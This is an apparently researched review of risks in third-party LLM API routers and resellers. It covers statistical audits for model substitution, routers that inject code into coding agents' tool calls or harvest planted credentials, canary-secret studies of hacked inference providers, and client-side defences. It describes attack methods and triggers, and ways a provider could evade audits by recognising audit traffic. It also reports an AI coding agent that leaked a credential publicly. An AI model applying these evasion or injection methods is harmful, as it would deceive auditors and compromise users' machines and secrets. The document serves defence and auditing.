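API-TAIL's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The mean test from the earlier example would have a power of only about 0.41 with 200 requests. The comparison is loose because that example assumed a substitute one standard deviation away, while most of these substitutes sometimes write text to which the named model assigns extremely low probability. The closest substitute was the previous Qwen release on short responses, where API-TAIL seems to need a number of requests closer to the example's. Doubling the audit to 400 requests raised its power from 0.33 to 0.62, so reaching 0.80 would probably take 600 or more.

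The 0.00 is the most worrying result in the table. With long responses from the developer's own platform, the older Qwen model was almost undetectable, and power never exceeded 0.07 even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. The same model was fairly easy to detect when it came from another provider. Detection therefore depends on both which model is substituted and how it is served, and an auditor can't know in advance how it will be served.

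The audit's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as plain and honest. The penalty settings were necessary, because without them the audit flagged Qwen's own developer 27% of the time on short responses.

- "Honest" rests on the providers' documentation and a short test of whether they obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 was secretly substituting on a few requests and passed, it counted as a success.
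- Ten other endpoints were outside this group because they used 4-bit weights, added a system prompt or ignored the temperature. API-TAIL flagged one that adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits on short responses and 99% on long ones, though it may well run the right model.

API-TAIL counts 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations, so it isn't meant to detect quantisation, which most of Cai and colleagues' methods failed to detect. Endpoints with 4-bit weights generally passed the test on short responses, so a customer who objects to quantisation needs a different test.

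Mei and colleagues also adapted two older tests, model equality testing and the rank-based uniformity test, to the same list of configurations. The rank-based test, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe in *DiFR*, ranks an API's response against about 100 responses from a local copy by their likelihood under the model. If the same model generated them all, every rank is equally likely. Both tests had zero power against 10% substitution on short responses. The comparison is fair for an auditor who must allow for unknown settings, but it doesn't show that the older tests fail when the settings are known.

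An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

### Auditing models whose weights are secret

API-TAIL can't audit Claude or GPT models, because only their developers have the weights. An outside auditor has to compare the suspect API with the developer's official one.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an API serves the model it names by asking for arbitrary choices. When models have to pick a letter, number or colour at random, they tend to pick some options more often than others, and this pattern differs between models. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. A chi-squared test on each question gives a p-value, and the Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values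 into one, giving most weight to the questions with the strongest evidence.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. It clearly separated nearly all of the 240 possible complete substitutions of one model for another from honest service. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models for which they calculated the price. But they tested partial substitution only in simulations based on stored answers, and small changes to the settings could make the right model fail the audit.

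Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method, IRIS, tests directly for partial substitution using requests for random numbers and strings. With 80 requests and 30% substitution, it had an average power of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover 218 of 272 pairs of models and exclude the 54 pairs that were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related.

IRIS also found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers hosting the same open-weight model, which its developers attribute to real differences in quantisation and software. An auditor who used one host as the reference for another would therefore find a difference almost every time, even if neither had substituted a different model. A proprietary model with one official API provides a clearer reference, but a reseller's hidden system prompt could still cause the reseller to fail the test.

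### The audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to resellers that academic researchers had used. It defines a *shadow API* as a service that sells access to proprietary models with its own credentials, gets around regional restrictions and doesn't document where it sends requests. OpenRouter doesn't count because it discloses its routing.

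In the published code of papers from ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024, 92 projects called a language model API, and 21 of them used at least one shadow API. A search of GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses eventually found 17 services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four have since closed.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited three popular services, labelled A, E and H, with eight models on each. They mainly used LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of revealing questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a database. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a model other than the one named. Another three (12.50%) matched the named model but were unusually far from its official version.

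The 11 failures are quite different from one another:

- Four matched a model from another family. GPT-5 on A and E came out as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, GPT-4o-mini on H as Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek-Chat on H as Gemma 2 9B.
- Three were other DeepSeek versions, including two cases in which the reasoning model came out as the ordinary chat model.
- Four matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

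A reseller that wants to save money has no obvious reason to do the last of these, so some such cases may be fingerprinting errors or the result of careless routing. The GLM matches are also doubtful. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, the two supposed copies of GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3.3% when the researchers ran it. Perhaps the services used different models for different prompts, or the test correctly rejected GPT-5 but misidentified the replacement.

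The 11 failures are too many to explain by chance alone. On six endpoints that the researchers set up themselves, three honest and three not, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest service 3% of the time and missed substitution 5% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But the trial was small and didn't include a reseller's hidden prompts or altered settings, which could raise that rate.

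Model equality testing, used as a second check, found a difference from the official API in 40 of 66 comparisons. The counts were 19 of 22 for A, 14 of 22 for H and 7 of 22 for E. The choice of reseller evidently mattered, but price did not indicate which one to choose, at least among these 24 endpoints.

An endpoint can pass an identity test and still perform too badly to be useful. The largest drop in quality was in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose fingerprint matched the official version on all three services. Its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% on Google's API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but they couldn't confirm this.

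Safety results also differed. With one jailbreak technique, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 and the shadow versions scored about 0.67, so a study that used the shadow versions would have made Google's model look safer than it was. With another technique, GPT-5-mini's score was twice as high through service A as through the official API, but both scores were low (0.04 and 0.02).

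Nobody knows how much published research is wrong as a result. The researchers didn't rerun the experiments in any of the 187 papers, and they audited only three of the 17 services, well after most of the papers were written. Their cost estimate of $115,000 to $140,000 is based on an assumption that 30% of the papers would need their experiments repeated. The study does establish that readers of these papers can't be sure which model produced the results. It recommends that researchers test such an endpoint before using it, repeat a few checks during the experiment, and publish the endpoint's address and raw responses.

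### How a provider could evade an audit

All these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognises an audit can serve the right model to the auditor and a substitute to everyone else. Known benchmark questions are the easiest to recognise, but many repetitions of one prompt also look unlike normal use. Miao and colleagues' method is vulnerable because it asks each of five questions 50 times, and model equality testing is vulnerable to a lesser degree. A provider can also train a cheaper model to imitate the expected fingerprint.

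A provider can make substitution harder to detect by recognising even some of the auditor's requests. If it recognises half of them and answers those with the named model, 10% substitution looks like 5%, and the mean test in the earlier example needs about 2,500 requests instead of 620. If it recognises all of them, the test can't detect the substitution, however many requests the auditor sends.

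The best defence is to make the audit look like ordinary traffic. API-TAIL has an advantage because it needs only one response per prompt and works with natural prompts. A company could in principle apply it to answers already received in its normal work, so the provider would have no separate audit to notice. The company would first have to recalibrate the threshold on its own kind of prompts, since an agent's long conversations full of code and tool results may have very different tails from the chat, code and mathematics prompts that Mei and colleagues used.

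## Measurements of routers and resellers that tamper with traffic

Statistical audits will usually miss a router that calls the right model but changes one command in the reply or keeps the passwords it has read. To find such routers, researchers have to give them something worth attacking and watch what happens, as Liu and colleagues did with 428 routers.

### How Liu and colleagues tested the routers

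The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free routers from public communities. According to Crosley, who read the full paper, most of the sample comes from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates, `sub2api` and `new-api`, dominate the free group.

Each router went through four steps:

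1. The researchers registered an account and obtained a key.
2. They connected a coding agent to the router from inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful commands can do no damage. The agent worked on a random selection of the researchers' own tasks and tasks from TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. These tasks normally require shell commands, package installations and file changes.
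3. They executed every tool call that came back, while the sandbox watched for outgoing connections, file changes and unusual processes.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the runs that the sandbox had flagged and sorted them into harmless rewriting, potentially malicious and confirmed malicious.

The traffic also contained *canary credentials*, working but worthless keys planted so that any use shows someone read them. Most were for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, and one was the private key to an Ethereum wallet with less than $50 in it.

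The rules for calling a router malicious were strict. A router counted as injecting code only if it turned a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or dependency. An AWS key counted as used only if activity attributable to it later appeared on AWS. Copying keys without using them would therefore not have marked a router as malicious.

### Two basic attacks and two ways to hide one

Liu and colleagues describe four classes of attack.

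- **Payload injection.** The router rewrites a tool call on its way back to the agent. It keeps the tool's name and a valid format, so the agent's software accepts the call.
- **Dependency-targeted injection.** The router changes only the name of a package in an install command, to a similar name that the attacker has already registered. The command still downloads from a trusted package index, so a check on web addresses lets it through. The bad package can also stay on the machine and affect later sessions.
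- **Conditional delivery.** The router behaves honestly until a condition is met. The condition can be a particular tool, a keyword, a sign of who the user is or how the agent is running, a time window, or a number of requests.
- **Secret exfiltration.** The router searches the traffic for credentials and keeps what it finds. It alters nothing, so the user has nothing to notice.

Liu and colleagues cite the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM as an example of payload injection at scale, and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* repeats the example. But LiteLLM's account mentions stolen credentials and does not mention rewritten tool calls.

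To find out whether agents would notice an altered call, the researchers built a proxy that carries out all four attacks. They sent 1,000 requests per attack through each of four agent programs: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. None checked whether the response was intact. The agents received an altered call they could use in 100% of payload injections and 99.6% of dependency-targeted ones. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the command from running, so these figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

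### What the 428 routers did

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 428 routers, or 2.1%, injected code. Seventeen free routers used planted AWS keys. The paper's abstract does not say whether these 17 were free or paid, and Crosley, who first wrote about the study from the abstract, reported that they were among the 28 paid routers. He corrected this in October after reading the full text.

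The table covers only 28 paid routers, too few to show that they are safer than free ones. If paid routers used planted AWS keys at the same rate as free ones, 17 in 400, a sample of 28 would still include no such router about 30% of the time. The code injection rate is higher among paid routers, at 3.6% against 2.0%, but the 3.6% represents a single router and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 18%. Liu and colleagues conclude that paying makes the service more stable but "does not prove tool-call integrity".

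The study tested whole routes, so a reseller that honestly forwards requests to a supplier that rewrites commands still counts as malicious. Many of the free routers may also share suppliers, so fewer than eight attackers could be behind the eight that injected code. A user's agent receives the altered command either way, but shared suppliers would make the 2.1% figure less precise than it would be with 428 independent routers.

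The figure also can't be applied to established aggregators, because the sample consists of free services and marketplace purchases and excludes enterprise and invite-only routers. Liu and colleagues mention OpenRouter and LiteLLM as background but did not test them. Large aggregators have contracts and reputations to lose, which is a reason to expect less tampering, but the study provides no evidence about them. Other researchers have since sent planted credentials through mainstream services. This method can reveal who reads a prompt, but it can't show whether anyone rewrites commands.

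### Why a short audit undercounts

One of the two routers with triggers began injecting code only after 50 requests, so an auditor who sent it ten requests would have found nothing wrong. Sending 60 would have exposed this router, but another could start only after 500.

The other router attacked only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval, which developers call "YOLO mode", and only on projects written in Rust or Go. YOLO mode helps the attacker because nobody reads the command before it runs. The two conditions also make the attack hard for an auditor to trigger by chance. If half of the auditor's test sessions run in YOLO mode and, independently, one in ten uses Rust or Go, only 5% of sessions would trigger it. Ten sessions would miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the auditor would need 59 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

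A router could attack only one particular customer, or only during a certain week, and an auditor using another account or testing at another time would never see it, no matter how many sessions they ran. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests may have missed other triggers. Even among the 428 routers, the count of nine is therefore probably too low, and nobody can calculate by how much.

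The number of malicious routers also doesn't show how many sessions are attacked. A router that tampers only with Rust projects in YOLO mode, where the agent runs commands without asking for approval, leaves most customers' traffic unchanged. A user's risk depends on how closely they match the attacker's target. A developer who runs an agent overnight on a machine with cloud credentials is a much closer match than one who asks occasional questions.

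### A later study that found no injected code

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported on 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Ten were cheaper than the official APIs, nine charged the same and one charged more. The researchers asked for code and setup instructions, then screened 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands, web addresses and encoded text. Two of the researchers reviewed all 91 responses that the screen flagged and found no injected code.

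Wu and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 0.09% on the rate of confirmed injection, assuming that the responses are independent. But responses from one relay are not independent, because an honest relay returns clean answers every time. The number of relays matters more, and 20 is a small sample. If 2.1% of relays injected code, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time, so the two studies are compatible. Wu and colleagues also sent only single requests with no secrets in them and never executed a tool call, so many triggers would not have been activated.

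The researchers did find a problem with permissions. Their requests to Claude Opus 5 prohibited tool calls, but four relays returned them anyway, 30 in total and 24 from one relay. The official API never did this, and neither did any relay when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The calls named a dummy tool that does nothing, so they would be useless to an attacker. It seems more likely that the relays lost the restriction while converting the requests to another format. An agent that executes every tool call it receives could still have acted on one its developer had forbidden.

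Five relays also reported far more input than the researchers had sent. For one GPT-6 Astra question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while two relays each reported 4,416, including 4,224 cached tokens. A hidden system prompt would add a fixed block of cached text like this, though a relay could also have made up the number. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that relay charged for the extra tokens.

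Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others gave answers to factual and reasoning questions that differed from the official model's. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Price was also a poor guide to individual services. One relay charged the official price and matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. It may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model.

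A relay that passed this test could still have been substituting models. In simulations that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company, the test raised a flag only 4% of the time.

### How an honest router inherits someone else's risk

A router operator who forwards everything faithfully can still expose users, because their requests may use a key or reach a server that a stranger controls. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to see how this happens.

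In the first, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people then used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven Codex sessions, at least one of which contained several different credentials. The people in those sessions presumably thought they had bought ordinary access, but the researchers owned the account and could see their work. The researchers can't always tell whether the key went directly to a router operator, to an unrelated person, or through a longer chain.

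For the second experiment, they set up badly protected relays as decoys, some on 20 web domains and others on 20 internet addresses. The decoys ran common relay software with known vulnerabilities or weak passwords. They received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, some of it probably routine scanning. Then other operators began to use the decoys as part of their own routes, and real work arrived:

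- about 2 billion tokens, with roughly 13 GB of readable prompts and responses;
- 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines;
- 99 different credentials inside those sessions.

The researchers could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions, 401 of which (91%) were running without human approval. An attacker in the same position would not have needed triggers or disguise, because the agents would have run even an obviously altered command. The researchers kept only totals, technical metadata and scrambled versions of the credentials.

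The 91% covers only people whose requests ended up at insecure relays. Their sessions are the ones a malicious relay would receive, but the figure is not an estimate for coding agents in general, since developers who buy the cheapest access may also take more risks with permissions.

Testing a router gives users little protection against an insecure relay behind it. Suppose a router picks one of ten upstream accounts at random for each request, and a stranger controls one of them. A single test request will miss that account 90% of the time, but an agent run of 50 calls has a more than 99% chance of reaching it at least once. The router's operator may not know about the problem either.

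### A decoy that strangers renamed and advertised

A smaller case from August 2026 involved both an insecure relay and an unexpected model. Security sites have retold it several times, but the original account is *The Coding-Agent Trap: When a "Free" LLM Endpoint Is the Adversary*, a diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center (ISC), which tracks attacks on the internet. The ISC's podcast episode *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (2026) links to the entry, and OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* dates it to 31 August.

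A researcher put a decoy server online that accepted requests in OpenAI's format. According to Security Arsenal, scanners soon found it, and someone relabelled it with the names of popular models and added it to directories of "free" model services. A real coding agent then connected and sent the conversation history, file listings, the folders it was working in, and the definitions of the tools it could run on the developer's machine. The decoy did not trigger any of those tools.

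The agent's user had presumably chosen a familiar model name from a list. Whoever wrote the list supplied that name, and it had no connection with the software on the server. The server's operator could have returned tool calls to the agent, which was ready to receive them, without breaking into the user's computer or changing any settings.

This is one session on one server, so it doesn't indicate how common the practice is. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports something similar from another operator's decoys. According to error logs, someone was using an exposed decoy as a failover in a production routing system, so an outage at the main provider would send live requests to a stranger's server. A second person, apparently an attacker, routed a working session through one of Zenity's decoys and exposed their own development environment, code history and scripts for scouting targets,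 so people who know about security can make this mistake too.

### The resale market behind the cheap routers

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes the businesses, known as *transfer stations*, that create much of this traffic. They sell access to several AI services at a fraction of the official price, often through Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Customers buy the seller's own credits anonymously. One advertisement offered Gemini 3.1 Pro for ¥32.9, or about $5.

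The seller keeps a pool of real accounts or keys and rotates customers' requests among them. Many transfer stations run on `new-api` or `one-api`, open-source programs that also handle billing, choose models and disguise where requests come from.

According to Unit 42, many sellers use stolen keys because they can't make money by buying tokens at full price and reselling them at a discount. Attackers get these keys through phishing, password-stealing software, carelessly published code and poisoned software packages. If they get into a developer's account, they can create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off usage alerts. In cases Unit 42 investigated, attackers found exposed credentials and connected them to a transfer station within minutes. The charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them.

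Unit 42 learns about this market mainly from victims, and it sells products that protect against the thefts, so its cases can't show what share of resellers use stolen keys. Low prices can also come from efficiency, promotions or unusual account arrangements, as Wu and colleagues note. Resellers can also save money by substituting a cheaper model, and the shadow API audit found signs of this at the services it tested.

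Stolen keys create a risk even if the reseller never reads or changes the content of a request. The legitimate owner may revoke a key at any time, and the request then moves to another account or model. Unit 42 also warns that sellers can search customers' sessions for sensitive data. Somebody was doing so along the routes through 17 routers, since AWS keys planted in that traffic were later used. A developer who buys cheap access could therefore have their own keys stolen and resold.

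### Defences on the user's machine

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can install without help from a provider. They used their own scripts to generate a test set of 1,000 harmless commands, 500 examples of payload injection and 500 of dependency-targeted injection.

| Defence | Payload injection | Dependency-targeted injection | Conditional delivery | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
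| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None, as it blocks nothing |

The *policy gate* blocks any shell command that downloads from a domain, or installs a package, that is not on an approved list. Its false positives were all downloads from mirror sites missing from the list. The perfect score holds only against an attacker who doesn't expect the gate. When the researchers simulated an attacker who expected it and used an approved domain or a script already on the machine, the attack succeeded every time. Crosley also noticed that one part of the paper describes a gate with no package list, which would miss a swapped package name.

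*Anomaly screening* scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns. Its false positive rate is 6.7%, and because malicious calls are rare, most of the calls it flags would be harmless. If one call in 10,000 is malicious, screening 10,000 calls gives about 670 false alarms and usually one real one. With the threshold tightened to allow 1% false positives, screening caught 43.5% of payload injections and almost no swapped packages.

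The *log* stores each request and response with the router's address and a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals later changes. Each entry takes about 1.26 KB. The log doesn't prevent tampering, but after an incident the owner can use it to find which sessions went through a bad router and which credentials to replace.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports a separate test that produced much lower scores. The test used 400 handwritten malicious tool calls, inserted into recorded runs of coding agents on three real bug-fixing tasks, with 1,200 attempts for each attack method and defence.

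- The built-in settings of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the attacks. This includes modes with automatic review, but the review requests also went through the malicious router, so the result doesn't show how well the reviewers would do on an honest connection.
- An allowlist of domains and packages stopped 31 to 44%.
- A separate language model that reviewed each call over a direct connection stopped 39 to 64%, depending on the model and the method of injection.

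The allowlist did worse than Liu and colleagues' gate largely because the attacks were more varied. A quarter of the 400 calls introduced bugs into the user's code, and many of those needed no download or new package. Calls that edited an existing file, which made up 49 of the 400 (about 12%), never triggered a review by the reviewing models.

Blocking also interrupted ordinary work, since 9 to 53% of the calls the reviewers blocked and 30 to 44% of those the allowlist blocked were harmless. These are shares of all blocked calls, so they can't be compared with the 1.0% and 6.7% in the table, which are shares of harmless commands. Three tasks are a small basis for precise rates, but the results make it hard to rely on the 100% in Liu and colleagues' synthetic test.

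An attack may not make the agent's work noticeably worse. In the same study, the share of tasks completed fell by less than one percentage point with two DeepSeek models and by about seven with Kimi and Qwen. The agent usually ran the malicious command and then continued the task.

A policy gate can also fail without warning. In Claude Code, a developer can build one as a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call. Crosley warns that if the hook crashes or takes too long, the call goes through the normal permission process, and in an auto-approved session it runs. A typo in the hook's file path silently disables the gate. The hook therefore has to reject anything it can't interpret, and someone has to check that it ran.

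None of these defences can prove that a command is the one the model produced, because the user's machine has no original to compare it with. If providers signed each response, the client could check it against the signature, but no major provider did this when Liu and colleagues looked.

Checking the response cannot protect a secret that the router has already read in the request. Crosley advises developers to keep credentials out of the agent's context where possible and to give each credential as little access as possible. They should also replace any credential that has passed through a router they no longer trust.

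## Planted credentials that trace who reads a prompt

Liu and colleagues planted AWS keys and found that some free routers use the secrets that pass through them. The security company Dragos ran a similar but much larger test on widely used AI services. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November 2026. From July to November, his team sent nearly two million prompts containing unique links and canary credentials, then watched for anyone using them.

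### How one planted secret identifies one request

Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*. The secrets included keys to empty AWS accounts, passwords for remote login, web links and references to private code repositories. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, also lists hostnames. Moore's team controlled whatever each secret led to, so it could see any attempt to use one.

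Suppose the team sends a key to a host at 14:05 on 20 October, in a request marked for zero data retention (ZDR). If someone tries that key the next day, the team can look up which request carried it, where the request went and which privacy settings it had. The team also learns the time and network address of the login attempt.

An ordinary agent conversation would make a poor test of this kind, because the agent resends a key planted at the start to every host that serves a later step. If someone then used the key, any of those hosts could be the source of the leak.

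When someone uses a planted credential, it shows which request leaked but not directly who read it, because the request may have passed through a router, a provider and another company behind the provider. Comparing routes narrows the possibilities. If credentials leak when one developer's model is requested through several unrelated hosts, but those sent to other models on the same hosts don't, the most likely common factor is the developer.

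### Intruders at three providers

Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. Dragos has not named the providers.

In the largest breach, an attacker took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Every request Dragos sent in those windows leaked, but this doesn't mean that the attacker copied all of the provider's traffic that month.

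Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic close to where it entered the provider's systems. When one host rejects a request and an aggregator falls back to another, the first host may already have received the whole prompt. A developer who records only which provider answered would leave the first host off the list of possible leaks.

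The thief tried some keys within hours. The thief listed the accounts' storage, searched the services where AWS customers keep passwords, and tried to add users so they could return later. They also tried to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, which would be useful to anyone supplying resellers of stolen access. All this produced tens of thousands of calls to AWS. On 1 November the thief began using an AI-driven penetration testing tool called ARTEX, but only to check whether the keys still worked.

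One attacker seems to have had access to two of the three breached providers at once, because secrets from both were used on the same rented server. The three breaches may therefore be the work of fewer than three groups.

Dragos says that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. This is an inference, since the researchers could observe only the secrets they had planted. The inference is strong because the providers processed the planted prompts alongside customers' prompts, and an attacker copying incoming traffic would have had little reason to take only the planted ones.

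Other hosts reported break-ins that month, though nothing connects them to the Dragos cases. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in the inference engine SGLang and could have watched requests being processed on one server on 8 November. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at the host Fireworks AI exposed some chats from users of Notion, a note-taking service, who may never have heard of Fireworks.

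### Test samples that leaked from Together AI

Together AI published its own account, *Security event* (2026), on 21 November. The account concerns prompts that customers sent in June and July to the company's serverless service, which runs models on shared machines.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository. One of the company's AI coding agents then committed a credential for that repository to `xorl`, a public code project. An outsider found the credential and downloaded the samples. The prompts were for MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, and most dated from 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July.

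The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider tested secrets found in the samples. Together itself traced the route from a customer's prompt to the outsider trying the password in it. This supports the canary method, because Together found a specific cause on its own systems that fits what the decoys had revealed.

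The July dates would also fit the earliest breach in Dragos's study. But Dragos doesn't name that provider, so the match could be a coincidence.

Together says it had authorisation to collect the samples, and the leak happened because it still had them when the agent published the credential. Nobody had to intercept live traffic at the company, and a pinned provider and a correct model name would not have prevented the leak.

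### Sellers who read the prompts they serve

Prompts also leaked without a break-in. Dragos studied an AI inference marketplace that sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered very low prices, turned on request logging and collected secrets from the prompts they received.

The sellers the researchers traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac on home broadband in France, took passwords from two prompts, manually tried to log in to the researchers' servers, and later tested several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer.

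Routing by price makes it easy for sellers who steal credentials to attract prompts. Such a seller can charge less than its computing costs because it also profits from the credentials, while an honest seller has to cover those costs from fees alone. A buyer who sorts only by price may therefore favour sellers who have another use for the text.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net, 2026) points out that Dragos doesn't name the marketplace or say that it belongs to OpenRouter. The finding also doesn't show how many sellers behave this way, since it reveals only those who tried the planted credentials.

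### Requests that travel past the named provider

The AWS keys that the seller in France tested included one that Dragos had sent through a different router, not directly to the marketplace. That router was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. Its operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

This is *onward forwarding*, in which the company that accepts a request passes it to another, which may run the model or pass the request on again. A company may do this for ordinary commercial reasons, such as a shortage of machines or a cheaper supplier. The customer sees only the company that the aggregator names.

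Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems that it could not identify. Even with Dragos's tools, then, a customer would have trouble finding out who had received a prompt. The unidentified systems aren't necessarily malicious, because a host may rent capacity under another company's name. Dragos also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which could make even the right model fail a statistical audit.

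Pinning a request to one provider does not stop that provider from forwarding it. Suppose a developer restricts a request to provider A, and A sends it to provider B because A's own machines are busy. The aggregator has obeyed the filter, and its log correctly lists A as the provider, but B now has the full prompt, perhaps in another country and under another data policy. To rule this out, the developer needs a promise from A that it runs the model itself, or some technical evidence of where the model ran.

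In the clearest example, Dragos sent prompts containing secret links to American hosts that resell a Chinese lab's models. The same program opened the links as when Dragos sent prompts directly to the lab. Choosing an American host would not have kept a customer's data away from the lab.

### Why systems at MiniMax opened the links

The lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. Among requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds, so these requests evidently got no better treatment. Marked and unmarked requests may have gone through different hosts, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that the marking attracted attention.

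Dragos's report did not name the lab, but Reuters reported on 26 November that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026), which relays the same Reuters story, says that unidentified parties had opened the links.

MiniMax had already offered an explanation in a notice of 24 November, which anoni.net summarised. It said that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that these included requests identified as zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax said it had switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no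 sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

The explanation is plausible, though incomplete. Security software often opens links to check whether they are dangerous, and an automatic system would account for the large number of prompts. It would also explain why the privacy markings had no effect, if nobody had configured the monitor to follow them.

Two observations fit MiniMax's explanation less well. First, 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, a Korean news report, says that the test links opened 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them. A monitor meant to catch dangerous links would be more useful if it worked sooner, though it may have processed its logs in batches. Second, a program on a different cloud later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, and did so only for MiniMax's models. Checking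 a link for danger doesn't require copying a repository. MiniMax's explanation leaves unclear whether the program was another of its own systems or belonged to someone else who had obtained the text.

Companies that resell MiniMax's models also warned their customers. Novita published a privacy notice about MiniMax requests on its platform. Atlas Cloud went further and told anyone who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash through its service to treat every secret sent to those models as exposed. It asked customers to search their prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private links, and to revoke what they found.

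Atlas Cloud's advice is more cautious than MiniMax's account would require, since MiniMax says it recorded only links and network addresses. But replacing a key is usually little trouble compared with the damage a stolen one can do. A private link can also be a secret, because many file-sharing services let anyone with the link open the file.

### What OpenRouter did

OpenRouter, which had been working with the researchers, emailed users about MiniMax before MiniMax gave its explanation. According to 송, the email warned that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax's models and the models' answers, and advised users to replace their keys.

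On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and revoked the ZDR status of 125 endpoints. It said it had notified all potentially affected customers, including those of providers that had published nothing. It also began checking network paths for onward forwarding and adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. An endpoint that lost its ZDR status must pass validation to regain it.

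The 125 endpoints could belong to only a few companies. For example, five providers with 25 models each would account for all of them. OpenRouter also removed some endpoints as a precaution, so an endpoint that lost the status didn't necessarily leak anything.

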